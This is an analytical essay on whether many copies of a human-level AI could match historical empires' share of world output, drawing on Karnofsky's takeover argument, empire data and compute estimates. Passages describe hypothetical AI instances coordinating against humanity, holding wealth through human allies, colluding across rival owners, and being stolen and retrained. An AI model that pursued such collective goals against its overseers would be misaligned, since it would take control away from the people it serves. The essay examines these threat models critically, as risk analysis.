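# Whether many instances of a human-level AI could dominate the world economy as historical empires did

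## The question and the argument that started it

Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task that a person working remotely at a computer can do. Many warnings about advanced AI concern a "superintelligence" far cleverer than any human, but a separate argument requires only human-level AI. Because software is easy to copy, whoever builds one human-level AI can run a great many copies of it. If the copies all worked toward a common goal, they might come to produce and direct a share of the world's output comparable to that of a great empire.

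Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the core of this argument in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He described the point as unoriginal. The essay is about AI defeating humanity outright rather than dominating the economy, but it contains nearly every premise that the economic argument needs.

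### Models, instances and what they cost

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer uses computers to process an enormous amount of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until the model predicts that data well. The developer then trains the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anyone who has the resulting file and suitable chips can run the model.

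An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Many instances can use the same weights, so a company with enough chips can run thousands or millions at once, each on its own task and each starting with the same abilities.

Training an AI model costs far more than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs a user very little to run. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of running AI, since every instance ties up expensive hardware for as long as it works. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay offered a rule of thumb that, because language models mostly see each piece of training data once, a sum equal to the training budget buys about as much output as the model was trained on. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on a significant fraction of the text on the internet, so spending its training budget again on running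 it could produce roughly another internet's worth of text, though the commenter allowed for an error of about ten times in either direction. No single worker reads or writes nearly that much, so the training budget for one model can pay for a very large workforce.

The weights are also portable, so someone other than an AI's developer could command its instances. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky pointed out that a thief who takes the weights has the whole system without paying for a training run, and can retrain it to behave differently.

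### What "human-level" means, and how far AI had come by late 2026

The definition leaves out plumbing, surgery and farm work, because the AI has no body. It also doesn't specify which humans the AI matches. In 2022 Karnofsky had in mind skills like those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. By the 2023 interview his phrase was "as capable as the most capable humans". Much of the argument's force depends on the AIs being like a hundred million leading scientists rather than a hundred million typical office workers.

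Existing systems fit the term unevenly. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For programming work, its estimates are about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours, more than a working day, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. It scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but 51.4% on another benchmark, AutomationBench, according to Anthropic's own table, as reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so the gap is only a hint that a good score on one test is little evidence that a model can do a whole job.

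OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the start of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a similar concept to human-level AI. The most detailed outside study of AI doing skilled work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports a more modest description. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published the assessment on 5 November. Its central estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

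That is a large effect, but the work still depended on people. Staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly as an assistant and less through fully autonomous contributions. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in September.

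These figures are uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. By the end of 2026, AI was firmly established in coding and research but could not yet fully replace the people doing that work.

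If AI passes people in some skills years before others, it will be well above human level in many skills by the time it reaches human level in all of them. Several LessWrong commenters similarly objected that a population of human-level AIs would not stay human-level for long, and they may well be right. The reason to hold ability fixed anyway is to find out how much AIs could do through numbers alone.

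### Karnofsky's argument, premise by premise

The older argument for AI takeover, which Karnofsky associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, assumes an AI with what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Such an AI could redesign itself, break into software across the world, manipulate people with ease and invent overwhelming weapons. Many people doubt that intelligence would make all this possible, so Karnofsky drops the assumption and examines whether the argument still holds.

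1. Someone builds a human-level AI. He supposes that this happens around 2036, borrowing from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. For simplicity he imagines a single system from a single training run.
2. Running the system costs far less than training it. The builder can therefore turn the training hardware over to running instances, and has a huge population at once (several hundred million for about a year, on his figures).
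3. The population grows. Instances do paid work, and the money buys or rents more hardware. Other instances research ways to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same chips carry more of them, and the additional instances do more of both.
4. The instances become rich as a group. If each can earn a lot compared with the average person, together they could form a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Karnofsky is less definite here: he says it is hard to know how fast this would go, but that it seems quite possible.
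5. The instances coordinate with one another against people.

He concludes from these that humanity would face a rival with similar skills and comparable or greater numbers and resources, and that this would be a civilization-level problem even if none of the AIs were geniuses. He asks the reader to imagine a vast and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, and sees no reason to be less alarmed if AIs were doing it.

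Karnofsky treats the coordination premise differently from the other four. He stipulates it, "for some weird reason", without arguing that AIs would want to overthrow anyone, and leaves motive to later essays. He argues that people rarely have anything around that could end civilization if it tried, and that such a capacity is worth worrying about before anyone knows what would trigger it.

A LessWrong commenter objected that corporations would own most AIs and would use other AIs to keep them in line. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take such control for granted, and that the matter was outside the essay's scope anyway. The commenter replied that AIs would have to want to combine, be willing to, and be able to, and that the essay assumes all three. This seems correct. It is fair to set motive aside to isolate a question about capacity, but the ability to combine is part of capacity,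 so it needs an argument rather than an assumption.

Karnofsky also considers a different outcome from the one discussed here. By defeat, he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. Economic dominance means receiving or directing a share of world output comparable to that of the largest empires, which could happen without anyone being defeated in his sense. The two topics overlap in his fourth premise, the virtual economy, and in an exchange he had with a reader. The reader asked whether a population of human-level AIs would differ much from a population of humans with other goals, since civilizations have collided before. Karnofsky replied that the cases were quite analogous, that such collisions are often disastrous for the losing side, and that this time the losing side could be all of humanity.

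### A chain of conditions

Pulled apart, the claim that many human-level AIs could dominate as empires did rests on six conditions. Karnofsky's essay gives them very unequal support.

| Condition | What it requires | Treatment in Karnofsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Enough chips and power to run a vast population of instances | Argues for it, with an estimate |
| Competence | Each instance, on its own, does a skilled person's remote work | Assumes it |
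| Coordination | Output per instance holds up as the group grows | Assumes it; a footnote suggests that AIs could email one another |
| Shared goals | The instances pursue the same ends as one another | Stipulates it |
| Share of output | The added labour turns into goods and income on an imperial scale | Argues for it briefly, mainly from trading and research |
| Political control | Someone gains the power to make and enforce decisions over people and territory | Sketches routes in an appendix |

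Number, competence and coordination multiply together. Let $N$ be the number of instances, $a$ the work one instance does alone compared with a person, and $c$ the fraction of that work that survives when instances have to operate as a group. The effective workforce is then roughly

$$L = N \times a \times c$$

in units of human-equivalent digital workers, each unit being the AI activity that does one person's working day of output on tasks the AI can do. With a hundred million instances, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the workforce is ten million. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A shortfall in one factor can be made up in another, so mediocre AI in enormous quantity might still count for a lot. If any factor is close to zero, though, so is the product, and a billion instances that cannot finish a job together add very little.

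Shared goals play a different role, because they determine which instances to count together. Two groups of fifty million instances that work against each other do not have the combined power of a hundred million. The share of output that $L$ can produce then depends on everything else labour needs, including machines, materials and the ability to do manual work. Wealth is also not the same as political control, since a very rich company ordinarily obeys the law of the country where it is based.

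The full claim requires all six conditions to hold. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all six hold is then $0.8^6$, or about 26%. The true figures could be much higher or lower, and this kind of calculation is easy to abuse, since adding enough conditions makes any claim look hopeless. But it shows how someone can be fairly confident about each condition and still doubt the full claim. The claim could also turn out to be partly true, if AI produced as large a share of output as historical empires did but nobody gained political control from it.

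### Who would be doing the dominating

"The AI dominates the economy" describes at least three situations, and they have different winners.

Karnofsky's essay is about instances that act for themselves. This is the only one of the three cases in which "the AI dominates" is literally true, because the AIs hold the wealth and decide what happens to it, if necessary through human allies who rent property and servers for them. It requires the instances to be strongly aligned with each other, meaning they pursue the same goals, but misaligned with humans, meaning they don't pursue what their developers or users intend.

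Instances might instead serve one owner. The owner, who could be a person, company or state, would be their principal, meaning the party on whose behalf they act, and would be the one to dominate. This would involve no technical failure, since the AIs would be doing as they were told. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he would find such a world very scary too, because whoever leads on AI, or is least cautious with it, could end up with a great deal of power and might have terrible values. This is perhaps the closest fit to the comparison with empires, since an emperor also ruled through many people who carried out his orders.

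If AI had many rival owners, it could do most of the world's work without anyone dominating. Economists could correctly report that AI accounted for half of world output, as they might once have said of steam power, but that figure would not show who was in charge. Having many AIs can even be a protection. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky described a tolerable future in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and hold them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals now.

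Late 2026 looked most like this last case. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely cited ranking, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. This arrangement may not be stable, since one owner could pull far ahead of the rest or steal their weights. Karnofsky also argues, against those who trust in a balance of power, that rivalry between owners gives little protection if the AIs on every side would rather cooperate with each other.

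## What historical empires controlled

Historians usually measure how much an empire controlled by its land, population or economic output, and the three measures give quite different rankings. Duration matters too, since holding a large share of the world for two centuries is more impressive than holding it for two years.

Most of the land areas in the table below come from Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). Taagepera measured empires' areas on maps in historical atlases, and defined an empire's duration as the time it spent above half its maximum size. The durations in the table use this definition and his figures, except for Rome's, which is the time it was a single state (about 200 BC to AD 395, according to Scheidel's *The Stanford Ancient Chinese and Mediterranean Empires Comparative History Project* (2005)).

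Most estimates of historical shares of world output come from Angus Maddison, a British economist who reconstructed the size of past economies. He put China at a third of world output in 1820, as quoted by the website Silicon Canals. For 1913 he put the United Kingdom at about 8% and India at about 7.5%, and the other colonies and dominions bring the British Empire's total to roughly a fifth. Estimates for the Roman, Mongol and Spanish empires are much rougher because they multiply population by a guess at income per person.

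| Empire | Share of world population | Share of world output | Land (million km²) | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman, about 150 | 20–30% | 25–35% | 4–5 | 600 |
| Mongol, about 1300 | about 30% | unknown; about 30% if incomes were average | 24 | 85 |
| Spanish, 1600–1810 | 3–5% | 3–6% | up to 13.7 | 180 |
| Qing, about 1820 | 33–37% | about 33% | 14–15 | 250 |
| British, about 1913 | 23–25% | about 20% | 32 | 100 |
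| United States, 1945 (contested) | 6% | 30–40%; 27% by 1950 | 9.4 | 180 so far |

Rome's share of world output depends on how much people outside the empire earned. *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires* (Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, 2025) uses an average income of $900 a year in 1990 prices for the Roman Empire, $750 for Han China and $690 for the Aztec Empire. If people outside the Roman Empire earned about as much as the Han or the Aztecs did, an empire with 20–30% of humanity produced 23–36% of world output.

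Land area is the worst of these measures. Taagepera points out that empires that set records for area often did so by absorbing nearly empty territory, such as steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. In the year 800, the Islamic Caliphate covered much more land than Tang China but had about 34 million people to China's 50 million. The Spanish Empire at its peak covered almost as much land as the Qing but had about a tenth as many people.

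The United States is a contested case because it ruled few people outside its own borders. Its citizens produced most of its output at home, while the Second World War had wrecked many other large economies. By 1950 the American share of world output had fallen to about 27%, mostly because those economies were recovering. A country can evidently hold a share of world output as large as an empire's for a while without ruling one in the usual sense.

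None of these figures is precise. *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020), a post on the blog Book and Sword by a specialist in ancient Persia, counts proposals for big changes to Taagepera's figures for at least eleven empires. Popular claims can be much less reliable. *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*, on the same blog, pokes fun at the claim that Persia ruled 44% of humanity in about 480 BC, since the blogger had once spent months hoping to estimate the empire's population to within a factor of two or three. Another common figure for Persia's share is 12%.

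### Estimating output without statistics

No Roman official calculated the empire's total output, so modern scholars have to infer it. Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, describe three ways to do so. Scholars can add up what people consumed or what different groups earned. They can also estimate average income from known wages and the cost of subsistence, using the usual ratios between these and average income in better-documented pre-industrial economies.

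The economist Raymond Goldsmith's estimate for AD 14 shows how the consumption method works. He started with wheat, at 112 sesterces per person per year, and raised this to 130 to include other grains and to 200 to include all food. He added 75% for everything else that households bought, then another 30 sesterces for government and investment. With 55 million people, this gives

$$(200 \times 1.75 + 30) \times 55 \text{ million} \approx 21 \text{ billion sesterces.}$$

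Almost every number in this calculation is a judgement call, including the price of wheat. The historian Keith Hopkins earlier calculated a minimum of 8.2 billion sesterces, which covers only subsistence and seed. Scheidel and Friesen estimate close to 20 billion for the mid-second century, and Alfani and colleagues use 21.5 billion for AD 165.

The agreement between these totals is limited support for either one, because they rest on different estimates of population and income per person. Alfani and colleagues divide their 21.5 billion sesterces among 75 million people, which comes to about 287 each, whereas Goldsmith had 380 each for a smaller population. The dates are 150 years apart, so some of the difference could be real. Scheidel and Friesen call their own reconstruction "controlled conjecture", because wages, prices and incomes have to fit together and the results can be compared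 with other societies. For example, they think it very unlikely that Rome as a whole was as rich per person as the Netherlands in 1600, which had peat for fuel, high literacy and a working bond market.

For recent centuries, researchers mostly start with countries' incomes in a benchmark year, adjusted for differences in prices, and work backwards using estimates of past growth. Small errors in those estimates compound over time. Overstating a country's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year between 1820 and 1990 makes its 1820 economy look about 30% too small.

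The choice of benchmark year also matters. Bolt and van Zanden tested several benchmarks for the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, and kept his original 1990 one for the earlier period (*Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, 2024). In a chapter for the OECD, they also graded the underlying data from 1 (high quality) to 4 (low). For 1820, Western Europe, East Asia and the "Western offshoots" such as the United States got a 3, and every other region got a 4. A share of world output requires an estimate for every region, so China's share would be uncertain even if the figure for China were perfect.

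According to Silicon Canals, the economic historian Gregory Clark objected that Maddison placed people before 1820 closer to bare survival than the evidence justified. If Maddison underestimated everyone's income by the same proportion, empires' shares of the world economy would stay the same, but uneven errors would change them. It seems reasonable to treat the Qing figure of 33% as roughly 25–40%, and the older figures as even less certain.

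### What the rulers could spend

Most of an empire's output was food that its farmers grew and ate. The ruler could control only the part that reached the treasury and any labour or goods that officials could demand directly.

The Roman state took a small part of the empire's output. Alfani and colleagues put taxes at about 5–7% of total product, and Scheidel and Friesen put the combined share of the state and local government at not much more than 5%. On a total of 21.5 billion sesterces, 5–7% is 1.1–1.5 billion. About two-thirds of public spending went to the military, which left around 2% of the empire's output for the court, the administration, free grain for the city of Rome and everything else.

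So an empire that produced perhaps 25–35% of world output had revenue equal to about 1–2.5% of world output. Emperors couldn't spend all of this freely, since one who stopped paying the army was unlikely to last long. But revenue leaves out some of their power, such as the use of conscripted labour. Han China took perhaps 10% of an average farming household's yield in land and poll taxes, and it also conscripted people to build infrastructure.

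A modern state can direct far more. At the peak of the Second World War, the US federal government spent around 40% of national output, much of it borrowed. If the country then produced a third of world output, the government was directing about 13% of world output, at least five times the share Rome's government directed. The difference came from how much the US government could tax and borrow, since the American economy was not five times as large a part of the world economy as Rome's had been.

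An AI's owner might keep a much larger share of what its instances earn than Rome kept of a harvest, because instances need chips and electricity but no food. But competition between AI companies could push that share down to almost nothing. In either case, knowing how much AI produces isn't enough to know how much its owner can spend.

### What kept empires from growing larger

Slow communication was one limit on the size of empires. According to Taagepera, no state before about 650 BC covered more than 1.1 million km², while the largest state at any time since has covered at least 2.3 million. He attributes the jump to better methods of governing at a distance, including the relay stations used to carry messages across Persia. *Empires* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) divides 98 major empires into "Runner" empires before 600 BC, "Rider" empires up to 1800 and "Engineer" empires since, names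 that suggest how quickly an order could travel. Distance also seems to have shaped the Roman Empire. *Empire Shapes, Languages, and Reigns* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) finds that its borders mostly fit a simple rule of 400 km inland and 2,200 km from Rome.

But slow messages can't have set a hard limit on an empire's size. The Spanish Empire reached 13.7 million km² by 1780 and the British Empire 23 million by 1850, both before telegraph cables linked Europe to its distant colonies. A ruler whose letters took months to arrive could still hold a colony, but had to let someone else govern it.

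That created a second problem, because governors had interests of their own. A governor with enough power to run a province could also have enough to take it for himself. China split provincial authority among three officials who watched one another, and rotated officials between posts. The Han dynasty also moved wealthy provincial families to the capital region at least six times, which Alfani and colleagues think held back the provinces' economies. Rome instead brought local elites into its administration.

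When these arrangements failed, an empire could keep formal authority over territory long after its ruler had lost control of most of it. According to Taagepera's figures, the Caliphate had formal authority over 9.5 million km² in 847 but controlled only 4.6 million. By 885 it had formal authority over 8.3 million km² and controlled 1.8 million.

Garrisons were expensive. Rome had almost 400,000 soldiers and stationed many of them in frontier provinces, which tended to be poorer than the interior, so taxes from rich regions paid for troops in poor ones. Conquering a province weakened the treasury if the province's taxes didn't cover its garrison.

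Some empires also broke up or shrank after a ruler died. The Indian ruler Harsha's empire broke up quickly after he died in 648. Charlemagne's empire covered 1.2 million km² at his death in 814, and after the permanent partition of 843 the largest piece covered 0.35 million km². Timur's empire shrank from 4.4 to 2.7 million km² in the ten years after his death in 1405. Where an empire depended on one person's authority, the ruler's death is the obvious explanation for the losses, though these dates alone don't prove it.

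Finally, provinces and subjects revolted. The Mongols had lost China by 1368 after a revolt that began in 1351. Spain's territory shrank from 13.7 million km² in 1810 to 0.9 million in 1830 as most of Latin America became independent. Alfani and colleagues argue that high inequality made such instability more likely, and that the Aztecs' harsh and uneven treatment of their subject peoples led some of them to side with the Spanish.

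Most empires eventually declined under these pressures. Taagepera found that among 78 large states that had risen and fallen, the median state stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, with no trend over five thousand years. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more. States that expanded slowly tended to last longer, though the correlation was weak.

A population of AIs would escape some of these limits. Its messages would take well under a second, and the death of a ruler needn't matter if the AIs were acting for themselves, though it might matter as much as ever if they served one person. Garrisons would remain a problem, since holding territory takes people or machines on the ground. The problem of officials with their own interests might disappear or be just as bad, depending on whether the instances share goals.

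### Three thresholds

No empire has ever ruled the whole world. The British Empire at its largest covered about 27% of the world's land outside Antarctica, and the Qing ruled at most about 37% of its people. Taagepera measures how concentrated the world is with an "effective number" of states,

$$N = \frac{A^2}{\sum_i A_i^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the area of each state and $A$ is the total. If one state held everything, $N$ would be 1, and if ten states held equal parts, it would be 10. The lowest value it has reached is 9, in 1925. The same measure using population has never fallen much below 5. Taagepera's long-run trend reaches a single world state around the year 4000, though he warns that extrapolation isn't prediction.

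Matching an empire requires much less than defeating humanity in Karnofsky's sense, because even the largest empires left most people outside their borders, often under governments that could fight back.

The table and the Roman budget suggest three separate thresholds for "dominating as historical empires did". The exact cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary.

1. *Share of world output.* A single principal, or a group of instances acting together, receives or directs production worth at least 20% of world output. This is about the British share in 1913, and the low end for the largest empires. With world output at around $120 trillion a year, it is about $24 trillion.
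2. *Revenue directed at will.* The same party can decide how to spend at least 2% of world output, or about $2.4 trillion a year, after paying the costs of producing it. That is within the range of Rome's revenue, and far below what Washington directed in 1945.
3. *Political control.* The same party can make and enforce decisions over at least 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. At a minimum, it can tax them and stop them from leaving its rule.

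Spain fails the output and population tests by a wide margin, although it is generally considered an empire. Using Spain as the standard would lower both thresholds to around 3–5%. The higher thresholds fit the original claim better because it concerns the greatest empires.

A state can pass some of the thresholds without passing the others. The United States in 1945 passed those for output and revenue but governed only about 6% of the world's population.

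## How many instances could run

Most estimates of how many AIs could run at once come down to one division:

$$\text{population} = \frac{\text{available computing capacity}}{\text{capacity needed per instance}}$$

Stewart Hunter and Taylor used this formula in a 2024 project for a course on AI governance. They point out that a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have about the same effect as doubling the US workforce. But if each AI took a huge amount of computing to run, inventing it would change the world little at first.

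The number of instances that could run is the total computing power available divided by the computing power each instance needs. Both quantities are uncertain, because the total depends on whose chips are counted and nobody can measure how much a human-level AI needs until one exists.

### Reusing the training hardware

Karnofsky estimates that the builder of a human-level AI could run several hundred million instances of it for about a year, assuming the builder uses only the hardware that trained it.

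Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. Suppose an AI took $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and needs $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run. Spending the training budget a second time would then buy

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 317 \text{ million years}$$

of running time, which agrees with Karnofsky's figure. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same hardware could run about 1.2 billion instances at once, for as long as the chips lasted.

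The weak point is the $10^{14}$ figure. Such figures usually come from estimates of how much computation the human brain does, on the theory that a machine with the same abilities would need about as much. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses $10^{15}$ for the brain, which would cut 317 million years to 32 million. A human-level AI might also need far more or far less computation than a brain.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor filled in the formula in several other ways and got very different answers for the same year. They took $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP as the largest training run feasible by 2030. Spread over 100 days, that is enough capacity for 23 million brains at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each. They also started from the amount of text OpenAI's models produced in 2024, equivalent to about 900,000 people each processing ten words a second. If computing capacity grows ten thousandfold by 2030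 and the computation needed per word stays the same, 900,000 becomes 9 billion. But if the 2030 model is a hundred times the size of GPT-4, and each chip therefore runs it a hundred times more slowly, a leading company's chips could support only about 26 million.

Estimates for 2030 range from 23 million to 9 billion instances, and most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much computing the future AI needs. The average across all methods and years is 2.8 billion, but excluding the ten highest and ten lowest estimates lowers it to 61 million.

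Counting only the training hardware may also give too low an estimate. A company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid almost every other customer for rented chips. Existing contracts and rival AI companies would slow it down, but the upper limit is all the AI chips in the world.

### Counting by tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of how many "human-equivalent digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could do at the time. It based the estimate on what existing chips were already doing.

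Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. Epoch's researchers first used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced in a day.

One estimate started from the hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and used around 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models rather than for research and training. If these chips ran at 5–30% of their theoretical speed, they could do about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. A model does about two operations per token for each weight it activates, and the researchers guessed that GPT-5 activates 50–300 billion weights at a time. Each token would then take 100–600 billion FLOP, so the chips could process roughly 10–100 trillion tokens a day.

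The other was to start from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at four thousand tokens each that is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software developers who use the model directly gives

$$4 \text{ billion} \times 4{,}000 \times 1.25 = 20 \text{ trillion tokens a day.}$$

A mixture of the two approaches had a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The researchers thought this was roughly right because Google's models had reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a bit over 30 trillion a day. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats a later Google figure as very likely including input tokens as well as output tokens. At the article's assumed ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, Google's models would have generated only about 3.5 trillion tokens a day in July 2025.

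People think at around 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day of thinking comes to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The alternative estimate was based on METR's software tests, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match the output of 2.4–24 million workers.

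Epoch AI combined the two and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

Meta's token use gives some reason to prefer the conversion based on METR's tests. The company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If 240,000 tokens were worth a day of human work, each employee would have had the equivalent of four full-time assistants, and it would be surprising if Meta had been getting five times as much done. On the METR conversion, each employee had the equivalent of between an eighth of an assistant and slightly more than one, which is easier to believe.

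The article also compares its answer with the brain-based method, by which OpenAI's $10^{25}$ FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 human brains. Epoch AI calls this "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million, but the correct ratio is 70. Either way, each digital worker uses a small fraction of the computation that a brain is thought to use. AI may be able to do human work with very little computation. Or the tasks GPT-5 can do may be the ones that need the least, in which case an AI that could do everything would need much more.

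The estimate counts digital workers rather than instances, so it already combines the number of instances with how much each one gets done. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, writes 3 million tokens in 24 hours. On the METR conversion, that is between 0.4 and 4 days of human work, so one instance does very roughly the work of one worker. A faster instance would count as several. Multiplying the estimate by competence would therefore count competence twice, at least for the tasks that the AI can do.

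### The world's supply of AI chips

H100 equivalents measure a chip's theoretical peak speed at a type of arithmetic that AI companies commonly use. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that this is an imperfect proxy for how chips perform in practice.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that companies had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. Chips take months to install, so perhaps 12–16 million were running by then.

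The total has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Growth has recently been slower. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That figure is for new sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. A November entry puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. If that applies to the whole stock, the 16 million or so sold by the autumn of 2025 had become about 40 million a year later.

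Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes chips made in China).

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so chip ownership doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they were using about 6.1 million, or roughly 40–50% of the chips then running. The rest were doing things like recommending videos and adverts, generating images, and running models from smaller developers.

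### Extending the estimate to all chips

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, seven million digital workers on 480,000 chips, works out to about 15 workers per chip. At that rate, all 15 million chips counted worldwide in January 2026 could have supported about 220 million digital workers if they had done nothing else. That is 6% of a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. Matching the whole workforce would take four doublings of the number of chips, or 28 months if it doubles every seven months and 36 months if it doubles every nine.

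Here is the same calculation for some other groups of chips:

| Chips doing the work | H100 equivalents | Digital workers, at 15 per chip | Share of world workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | 0.2% |
| Half of the five labs' chips, end of 2025 | 3.1 million | 46 million | 1.3% |
| All of Google's chips, end of 2025 | 5 million | 75 million | 2% |
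| All chips, January 2026 | 15 million | 220 million | 6% |
| All chips, autumn 2026 (extrapolated) | 40 million | 600 million | 17% |

The 46 million figure is probably the most realistic estimate of how many instances leading AI companies could deploy at the end of 2025, because OpenAI was using about half of its computing capacity for research and training. The other half was already being used to answer questions from around a billion users.

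No single owner could have deployed anything like 220 million digital workers. Google had more chips than any other company, but that was only about a quarter of the world's total, and it rented out many of them or used them for other purposes. This could change quickly. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. They would have around 80% of it within five years.

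All these figures assume 15 workers per chip, which is a very uncertain estimate. Applying its original 90% interval gives 12 million to 9 billion digital workers for the chip stock of January 2026. At the low end, matching the human workforce would take another eight doublings, or five to six years. At the high end, the chips could already have supported two and a half times as many digital workers as there are human workers.

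The number of chips contributes little to this range, since OpenAI's total was probably between 800,000 and 1.4 million. The share of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve could vary by a factor of six, and so could the number of weights that GPT-5 activates. The biggest uncertainty is how many tokens equal a day of human work, with candidate values from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. Careful measurements of how many tokens AI uses to do real jobs would therefore narrow the range much more than better data on chip sales.

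As a partial check, Epoch AI more recently estimated how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model roughly as capable as GPT-5. Blackwell chips make up about 40% of global AI computing capacity. Epoch AI worked out how long a rack of 72 chips would spend calculating and how long it would spend moving data, then adjusted its timing model to fit 111 measured runs.

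The chips' output depended heavily on how much text the model had to keep track of, because the chips must read a stored record of all the text before each new token to write it. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for AI agents writing code, they could write 6 billion, and with 128,000, only 500 million.

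If a day of human work takes 2.5 million tokens, around the middle of the METR range, and the rest of the world's chips are about as good at running AI as Blackwells, the three cases give about 1.7 billion, 520 million and 43 million digital workers. The earlier figure of 220 million falls within that range. But people working on long projects have to remember a lot about them, and if AI workers need to do the same by keeping it all in context, the lower figures are the relevant ones.

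### Do abler models cost more to run?

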